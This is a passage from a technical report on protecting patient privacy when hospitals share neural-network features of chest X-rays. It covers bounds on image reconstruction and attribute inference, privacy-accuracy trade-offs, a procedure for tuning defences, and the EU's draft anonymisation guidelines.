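where S is the matrix of prior information, E is the average over images, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. Steeper slopes make reconstruction easier and more noise makes it harder. The bound doesn't need the total entropy of natural images, as Xia and colleagues' conditional-entropy bound does, but S is also difficult to estimate.

A hospital can use the formula for I(x) to choose how much noise to add. Maeng and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 that was 92.7% accurate without noise. They added enough noise to give unbiased attackers an error of at least 10. Guessing the average picture gives a much smaller error, so this figure is only a measure of the noise. Accuracy fell to 22.1% when the network was cut in the middle. Training with noise, sending fewer channels and rewarding a high signal-to-noise ratio raised it to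 91.4%. When the network was cut after the first layer, the same changes raised accuracy to only 74.4%.

They also trained a classifier on published features, as the five hospitals want to do. At the same noise level, accuracy was 80.2% with an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-100 and 82.0% with one pretrained on a reserved fifth of CIFAR-10. The hospitals might similarly pretrain their encoder on public X-rays.

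Differential privacy also implies a minimum error for unbiased attackers, so Maeng and colleagues could compare it with Fisher-based noise. At a minimum MSE of 0.01, accuracy was 87.5% with Fisher-based noise and 33% with differential privacy. Differential privacy needs more noise because it assumes the worst possible input and weights, while Fisher information is calculated from the slopes of the actual encoder. But differential privacy gives a broader guarantee, because it also protects against attribute inference and covers every patient.

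### Treating each direction separately

The Fisher bound can be much too low when an encoder preserves some aspects of an image and nearly discards others. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) corrects this with a bound that treats each direction separately. A direction is a pattern of changes across all the pixels, such as brightening the left lung and darkening the right. The eigenvalues of the average Fisher information matrix measure how strongly the features respond to changes along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

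Suppose an image has four such directions, with eigenvalues of 100, 100, 1 and 1, and ignore the prior for now. The older bound adds up the eigenvalues and then inverts:

4 / (100 + 100 + 1 + 1) = 4/202 ≈ 0.02

The new bound inverts each eigenvalue and then averages:

(1/4) · (1/100 + 1/100 + 1/1 + 1/1) = 0.505

An unbiased attacker can estimate two directions with a squared error as low as 0.01, but has a squared error of at least 1 in each of the others. The older bound is what we would get if the encoder had spread the information evenly, with an eigenvalue of 50.5 in every direction. The two bounds agree only when the eigenvalues are equal.

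With the prior included, the new bound is

average MSE ≥ (1/d) · Tr((E[I(x)] + S)⁻¹)

If the prior contributes 16 in every direction, as it does for the bell curve above, the new bound in the example is 0.034 and the older one is 0.015. The gap between them shrinks from a factor of 25 to about 2 because the attacker can use prior knowledge to guess the poorly preserved directions.

Many encoders add no noise at all, and both formulas then give zero or break down. Hwang and colleagues prove a separate bound for this case. If moving the image along some direction never changes the features, the attacker's guess cannot depend on that movement, and only the prior can help. With U holding all such directions, the bound is

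average MSE ≥ (1/d) · Tr((Uᵀ S U)⁻¹)

If the encoder in the example preserved two directions perfectly and ignored the other two, the bound would be (0 + 0 + 0.0625 + 0.0625)/4, or 0.031. But this requires the encoder to ignore the same directions for every image. The bound might be low for a method like DISCO, which removes different channels for different images, because each direction may matter for some image.

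Hwang and colleagues also extend the bounds to LPIPS and similar measures. If Ψ is the network that computes the features being compared, the bound without noise is

E‖Ψ(x̂) − Ψ(x)‖² ≥ (E‖J_Ψ P‖²)² / E‖ΔΨ + J_Ψ P s‖²

P keeps only the directions that don't affect the encoder's output. J_Ψ contains the slopes of Ψ, and ΔΨ is its curvature along those directions. The vector s is the slope of the log-probability of the image. The numerator is large if Ψ is sensitive to what the encoder discards, for example if the encoder removes fine texture and the similarity measure depends on texture.

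A single MSE is hard to interpret, so they propose a measure called the ratio to ceiling:

RTC = ln(ceiling / bound)

The ceiling is the value of the bound when the features contain no information. In the example with noise, the ceiling is 0.0625 and the bound is 0.034, so the RTC is about 0.62. An RTC of 0 means that, as far as the bound can measure, the features don't help the attacker.

### How well the bounds hold up

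Hwang and colleagues compared the bounds with real attacks. On images of Gaussian noise with linear encoders, the error of the best possible attack exactly equaled the MSE bound. On MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, no attack beat any of the bounds at the main settings, with or without noise. The MSE bound was reasonably close to the attacks' error for many linear encoders and for networks cut early. For trained networks cut in the middle or late, it was often far below the attacks' error.

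This looseness could mean that deep encoders protect images in ways the bound does not capture, or that the attacks were too weak. The deep encoders were attacked only with a search that used a diffusion model as its prior, because training a decoder for every encoder would have taken too long. On linear encoders that sent fewer numbers than the image had pixels, the trained decoder was the better attack. The bound may therefore be tighter for deep encoders than these results suggest, but the tests on those encoders were also less likely to expose a violation.

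The LPIPS bound was looser and barely changed as the encoder sent fewer numbers. The RTC was more useful. When it was below 0.01, the attacks recovered little from CIFAR-10, but some digits were still recognisable at 0.005. Digits are so uniform that averaging all the sevens produces a convincing seven. Anyone who knows the label, which is only 3.3 bits of information, can therefore produce a fair likeness. If the features are good enough to classify a digit, no encoder can prevent this. The hospitals would need to find out what RTC is safe for chest X-rays.

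All these guarantees depend on assumptions that real images do not quite meet. The mathematics requires the probability of an image to vary smoothly, but natural images occupy a tiny, sharply bounded part of the space of possible pixel patterns. Both teams therefore add Gaussian noise to the images first, and the bounds apply to the noisy images. Hwang and colleagues use noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker who recovered the clean image perfectly but missed the added noise would have an MSE of 0.01, so a guaranteed error of 0.01 or less may not protect the patient at all.

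The teams also have to estimate S from data. If they underestimate what an attacker knows about images, the minimum error they claim is too high. This happened to Maeng and colleagues on CIFAR-10 when they used smoothing noise of only 0.01, and an attack had less error than the claimed minimum. Hwang and colleagues take S from a well-trained public diffusion model, which does better on a mathematical check but still fails it in a few directions.

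Another weakness of the noise-free bounds is that it is hard to decide which directions an encoder ignores. Counting only eigenvalues of exactly zero is safe but gives very low bounds, so Hwang and colleagues also count those below 0.01% of the largest. At a cutoff of 1%, attacks violated the bounds. The 0.01% cutoff is an empirical choice with no proof behind it, because without noise even a tiny response can reveal a direction.

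Finally, the bounds limit the average error over all images, so some patients' images may be much easier to reconstruct than others. Maeng and colleagues suggest computing the Fisher information for each X-ray and handling those that are easier to reconstruct separately. For example, a hospital could withhold the features of a patient with an unusual spine.

### Attributes and other guarantees

A bound on pixel error does not limit attribute inference. Suppose an encoder sends one number, computed from an X-ray with 50,176 pixel values, that perfectly separates men from women. If all directions in pixel space are equally hard to guess and this number reveals one of them exactly, the minimum error falls by only one part in 50,176. The RTC is then 0.00002, which looks excellent even though anyone who receives the number can tell the patient's sex. Similarly, a pacemaker covers few pixels, so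 revealing it would hardly change the average error.

A lower bound on MSE may also fail to protect identity. In Guo and Du's comparison, two photographs of the same person differed by an MSE of about 0.09, so a guarantee that every reconstruction has an MSE of at least 0.09 would still allow an attacker to produce another recognisable picture of the patient.

Maeng and colleagues leave attribute inference to future work. The van Trees inequality can also bound errors in smooth functions of the image, so it might bound how precisely an attacker can estimate the size of a patient's heart. A yes-or-no attribute such as sex would need a different kind of bound.

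PAC privacy, which Xiao and Devadas introduced in 2023, could in principle provide a provable bound on reconstruction. It limits the probability that an attacker meets any chosen criterion, such as guessing an attribute correctly or rebuilding an image to within a given error. According to Hwang and colleagues, the results for encoders are so far purely theoretical, and nobody has tested the bound against realistic attacks.

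In 2023, Abhishek Singh and other researchers behind DISCO proposed post-hoc guarantees for an encoder that someone has already trained. Instead of hiding the difference between any two patients, the noise only has to hide differences between inputs that lie within a chosen distance of each other in a learned feature space. The method adapts a procedure called propose-test-release. *Renyi Differential Privacy of Propose-Test-Release* (2022) describes the standard version, in which the data holder does the following:

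1. It proposes a limit on how much the output can change when one record changes.
2. It tests how many records would have to change before the data broke that limit, adding noise to the answer to keep the test itself private.
3. It releases the output with a small amount of noise if the margin is large enough, and otherwise adds much more noise or refuses.

This can reduce the noise for inputs in regions where the encoder's output changes slowly. But Maeng and colleagues point out that the chosen distance is hard to interpret. A hospital could promise that X-rays less than 2 units apart are hard to distinguish, but it couldn't easily tell a patient whether that hides their age, their pacemaker or only small differences in brightness.

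## How much accuracy protection costs

When a defence makes the diagnosis less accurate, a better method might avoid part of the loss. The rest may be unavoidable, because the private attribute is related to the diagnosis and the hospitals can't fully hide the attribute without also hiding some information about the diagnosis.

### When hiding an attribute must hurt the task

Suppose the hospitals want to hide sex, and a disease affects 70% of the men and 30% of the women in their data. These shares are the groups' base rates. If the features reveal nothing about sex, a classifier that sees only the features must call the same share of men and women ill. Otherwise its answers would be a clue to the patient's sex. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, derive a minimum error from this:

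1. Let p₀ and p₁ be the two base rates, and q the share of each group that the classifier calls ill.
2. The error rate in a group is at least the gap between its base rate and q. If 70% of men are ill and the classifier flags 50%, at least 20% of men get a wrong answer.
3. Going from p₀ to p₁ by way of q is never shorter than going directly.

With e₀ and e₁ as the two error rates, this gives

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − q| + |q − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

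In the example, the error rates for men and women sum to at least 40 percentage points for any encoder and any classifier. If the groups are equally large, the average error is therefore at least 20%. An encoder can reach this minimum by flagging half of each group, choosing only ill men and including every ill woman. Its errors are then the ill men it misses and the healthy women it flags, exactly 20% of each group.

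Zhao and Gordon warn that the overall error rate can hide a loss of accuracy in a small group. If women make up 10% of the patients, a classifier that is right about every man and wrong about 40% of the women would have an overall error of just 4%.

The bound covers only predictions computed from the features alone. In the U-shaped arrangement, the hospital makes the final prediction and knows the patient's sex. The server could return a score that ranks each patient against others of the same sex, and the hospital could then diagnose the top 70% of men and the top 30% of women. In principle, this could be perfectly accurate while the features reveal nothing about sex.

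Real encoders hide attributes only partly. Zhao and colleagues measure what remains by the attacker's advantage, which is the share of women the attacker labels as women minus the share of men it labels as women. Unlike plain accuracy, this stays at zero for an attacker who always gives the most common answer. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) extends the bound to imperfect hiding by subtracting the distance between the two groups' features, which equals the best attacker's advantage:

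e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − advantage

For two equal groups, each percentage point of accuracy that the best attacker gains lowers the minimum average error by one point. If 70% of one sex and 30% of the other have the diagnosis, the minimum is 20% when the attacker does no better than chance, 10% when the attacker is right 60% of the time, and zero at 70%, because the correct diagnosis alone lets someone guess the patient's sex 70% of the time.

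The hospitals can use this limit to check their own tests. If no attacker could be right more than 55% of the time, the classifier's average error would be at least 15%. So if they measure an average error of 8% and their test attacker is right only 55% of the time, a better attacker must exist, unless the result is due to chance variation in the test.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound, but it is much weaker. At the same base rates, it requires the errors to sum to at least about 6 points when the advantage is zero, and it requires nothing once the advantage reaches 12 points. Their experiments are more informative. They compared nine methods on census records and face photographs, and none combined the best protection with the best accuracy. Adversarial training gave the best trade-off, while differential privacy either lost a lot of accuracy or hid little. The paper also plots a guaranteed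 minimum error for the attacker, but this isn't a true guarantee because it is calculated from the loss of a trained attacker.

The base-rate bound may not matter much for race and pneumonia. If the pneumonia rates in two racial groups of equal size were 32% and 28%, a protected classifier's average error would be at least 2%, but an unprotected classifier probably makes more errors than that. Any accuracy lost to protection would then come from the method, or from X-rays in which the signs of pneumonia are hard to separate from the signs of race.

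### When the attacker also has the diagnosis

In ARS, the hospitals publish each vector with its label, so the attacker has both. At best, the hospitals can then hope that the features reveal nothing about sex among patients with the same diagnosis. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that if the diagnosis is more common in one sex, features can't meet this goal and also hide sex from someone without the labels, unless the features are useless for predicting the diagnosis.

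To see why, suppose a yes-or-no classifier flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, among both men and women. It then flags 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66% of men and 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34% of women. The 32-point difference is the gap in base rates (0.7 − 0.3) times the gap in flagging rates (90% − 10%). It disappears only if the classifier flags ill and healthy patients equally often.

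### The privacy funnel

The hospitals can also state the trade-off without choosing a task. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, consider a recipient who is both the legitimate user of the data and the potential attacker. With X as the record, S as the private attribute and Z as what the hospital sends, the privacy funnel is

min over p(z|x) of I(S; Z), subject to I(X; Z) ≥ R

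The hospital has to send at least R bits of information about the record while revealing as little as possible about S. This reverses the information bottleneck, which keeps information about one chosen variable and discards the rest.

Suppose a record contains only the patient's sex and whether they smoke, each split evenly and unrelated to the other. If R is 1 bit, the hospital can send the smoking status and reveal nothing about sex, which *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls perfect privacy. If R is 1.5 bits, it has to add the sex of a random half of the patients, which leaks half a bit. If R is 2 bits, it has to send everything. An X-ray is harder to separate this way, because sex affects much of the picture.

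The funnel is hard to solve because mixing two acceptable solutions can give an unacceptable one. For example, one encoder might send the smoking status and another its opposite. Each is fully informative, but if a hospital switches between them at random without saying which it used, its output is useless. Makhdoumi and colleagues therefore use a greedy method, which starts with the unchanged record and repeatedly merges the two output values that reduce the leak most when combined, stopping when another merger would break the limit R. Choosing the best merger at each step may not produce the best final result.

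They also prove that keeping the leak small in bits limits attackers who measure success in other ways, but the limit is loose. With 0.014 bits of leakage, the proof guarantees only that an attacker's error rate falls by no more than 28 points. The method suits small tables better than images. *Deep Privacy Funnel Model* (2024) uses neural networks to apply the funnel to face recognition.

### How far trained methods fall short

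The best possible accuracy at each level of leakage forms a frontier. A defence below it could be more accurate, leak less, or both. *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2021) estimates the frontier with kernel encoders, whose best settings can be calculated from a formula instead of by training networks against each other. On US census data and celebrity faces, adversarial training mostly fell short of this estimate, and on the census data its results also varied widely between runs.

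In an artificial test, adversarial training did not completely hide the private attribute, a number, at any setting. The features revealed the number's size but not whether it was positive or negative. The simulated attacker minimised squared error, so without the sign its best guess was always zero, halfway between the two possible values. Knowing the size did not improve that guess, so training did not push the encoder to remove it.

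Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, train a neural network and a kernel encoder together, which lets them start from images. One task was to predict sex from a photograph while keeping the predictions independent of race. They scored unfairness by how much the predictions differed between racial groups. Adversarial training reached 92.5% accuracy with an unfairness score of 6.1. The estimated frontier, meaning the best achievable trade-off, included a point with 94.4% accuracy and a score of 3.1, so adversarial training was about two points less accurate and about twice as unfair.

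This gap may be somewhat overstated, because Dehdashtian and colleagues estimated the frontier on all their data without holding any back for testing. But they don't guarantee that their estimate is the best achievable, and some models trained on larger datasets beat it, so more data could help the hospitals more than further tuning. Equal predictions also don't prove that the features hide race.

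Matsui Smola and Smola found a similar shortfall on census records and on data about US criminal defendants, where most trained encoders were well below the theoretical limit. They also describe a simple way to move along part of the frontier. It starts with features that reveal nothing about the group among people with the same outcome, and replaces them with a constant for a random share of people. Replacing them for half the people halves both the leak and the predictive signal. The hospitals could use this as a baseline, though the other half of the patients would get no extra protection.

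### Features for tasks nobody has chosen yet

Features that are useful for many future diagnoses are also useful for many attacks, and a hospital can't deliberately remove an attribute that nobody has named. The privacy funnel even favors keeping unnamed attributes, because its objective rewards retaining everything except the named attribute, S. If the hospitals name race but forget disability, signs of disability count as useful information to keep.

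Restricting the features to a single task helps, but Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, prove that it can't solve the problem completely. The correct label already reveals some information, which they call fundamental leakage. They show that useful features must reveal more than this if every label has at least some chance of being right for every input. This assumption is reasonable for pneumonia, since radiologists sometimes disagree.

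Suppose half the patients have pneumonia and the features allow 90% correct diagnoses, 1.8 times the rate for guessing. The theorem then implies that an attacker with the features and the diagnosis can correctly infer some attribute about 1.8 times as often as an attacker with only the diagnosis. The theorem doesn't specify which attribute, and it could be an arbitrary grouping of X-rays that is of no interest to anyone. So we can't guarantee that the features reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis, but the theorem doesn't show that they reveal race.

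The hospitals would do better to keep the X-rays and compute new features for each research project, using an encoder trained for that project. They would have to keep track of earlier releases, because anyone with several sets of features for the same patients can combine them.

### Choosing a setting

Most defences have a setting that controls their strength, such as the noise bound or the weight λ. To choose it, the hospitals could do the following:

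1. Decide in advance how successful an attack they can tolerate and how accurate the diagnosis must be.
2. Measure both ends of the scale. Unprotected features show the most there is to lose. With no features, the classifier always gives the most common diagnosis and the attacker guesses from whatever else they know.
3. Try a range of strengths, from one that barely changes the features to one that ruins the diagnosis, with several runs of each. Sadeghi and colleagues used 70 to 100 settings and trained each neural encoder five times. Ten settings would probably be enough to find the useful range.
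4. Train a new attacker on the protected features at every setting, with as much care as the diagnostic model.
5. Compare defences at equal diagnostic accuracy. A defence that leaks less may simply have destroyed more of the features.
6. Record the accuracy for the worst-served group of patients as well as the average.
7. Choose a setting on one set of patients and measure it again on another, because the best of many results is partly luck.

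The hospitals should also compare the result with the accuracy of a model that each hospital trains on its own 10,000 X-rays. If the model trained on the protected features is no more accurate, they have no reason to share those features.

The following table uses invented figures to show what happens without the fourth step. The private attribute is sex, and half the patients are women. The fixed attacker trained once, on unprotected features.

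| Setting (invented figures) | Diagnostic accuracy | Accuracy for worst-served group | Fixed attacker | Retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No features | 60% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| No protection | 92% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Adversarial noise, weak | 91% | 89% | 72% | 93% |
| Adversarial noise, strong | 88% | 84% | 53% | 90% |
| Random noise, weak | 90% | 88% | 88% | 89% |
| Random noise, strong | 88% | 79% | 76% | 80% |

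Strong adversarial noise lowers diagnostic accuracy by four points and reduces the fixed attacker almost to guessing, but an attacker retrained on the noisy features is still right 90% of the time. Strong random noise gives the same diagnostic accuracy and protects better, reducing the retrained attacker's accuracy to 80%. However, it lowers diagnostic accuracy by 11 points for the worst-served group, compared with four points on average. If the hospitals had decided to tolerate an attack accuracy of no more than 60%, they should reject all four settings.

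### When to use encryption or trusted hardware

If no setting passes, or if the base-rate bound alone rules out an acceptable diagnosis, more tuning won't help. Encrypted computation avoids the trade-off because the server never reads the features. It is the better choice when a leak would do serious harm and the hospital can wait for the result. The main obstacle is speed, as it was for the language model in the MIXGUARD tests. A small X-ray classifier would need far less computation, so the hospitals should time their own model before ruling out encryption.

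Trusted hardware is usually much faster. The server decrypts and processes the data inside a protected part of its processor, which the server's owner should not be able to read. Before sending the key, the hospital can check which program is running there. The hospital still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and attackers may learn something from side effects such as timing or patterns of memory use.

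Neither option suits hospitals that want to publish features for anyone to use, because every user would need readable data. Hospitals could instead let researchers submit programs to a protected server and release only the results, applying differential privacy if those results could expose a patient.

### When the law treats features as anonymous

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, doesn't apply to anonymous data, so hospitals might hope that a good defence exempts their features. On 7 July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted a draft test for whether data is anonymous. The final version will replace a 2014 opinion, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on draft guidelines on anonymisation*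 gives 30 October 2026 as the consultation's closing date.

Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data is anonymous if it doesn't relate to an identified or identifiable person. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their name. The chance of identification must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, including hiring an expert or obtaining more data from a third party.

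Whether the features are personal data can depend on who holds them. The hospital keeps the X-rays, so the features normally remain personal data for the hospital. A cloud company that runs the rest of the network on the hospital's instructions has to assess the features from the hospital's position, so they are personal data for the company too, however much noise they contain. An independent research institute can assess them from its own position. If the hospitals publish the features, they have to consider everyone who might download them, which could include journalists and criminals.

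The draft has three criteria, and data that meets all of them is anonymous:

- **No Record Isolation:** no combination of values is unique to one person. A vector of 768 numbers for each patient will almost always fail this.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can connect the data to other records of the same person. The hospitals could test this with a network that matches a patient's features to another of their X-rays.
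- **No Inference:** nobody can learn something about a particular person that depends on that person's own data. Reading a patient's race from their vector could violate this. Using the published vectors to learn what pneumonia looks like, then diagnosing a new patient, would not.

Failing a criterion doesn't automatically make the features personal data, but the hospitals then have to show that nobody could realistically use the failure to identify a patient. The risk must be insignificant for every patient in the dataset, not just on average. An attack can count as successful even if it identifies only one person, provided the attacker can be confident enough that the identification is correct.

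Under the draft, a contract that forbids re-identification can support technical protection but can't replace it. Encryption doesn't count as anonymisation, because someone can reverse it. The hospitals also can't rely much on attacks being expensive, since the EDPB notes that most known techniques run on ordinary hardware and expects AI agents to make them cheaper still. If the protection depends on a secret, such as the masks in ARS, and the secret leaks, the hospitals must reassess whether the data is anonymous.

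Sweden's regulator was similarly cautious about the weights shared in the federated heart-failure project. Hospitals that send one vector per patient should therefore expect to treat the vectors as personal data. They would need a legal basis for sharing them, and adversarial noise or a trained encoder would serve as a security measure. If hospitals claim the vectors are anonymous, the EDPB expects them to document the process and their tests. It also recommends repeating the assessment from time to time, because attacks improve and more data becomes available to link.
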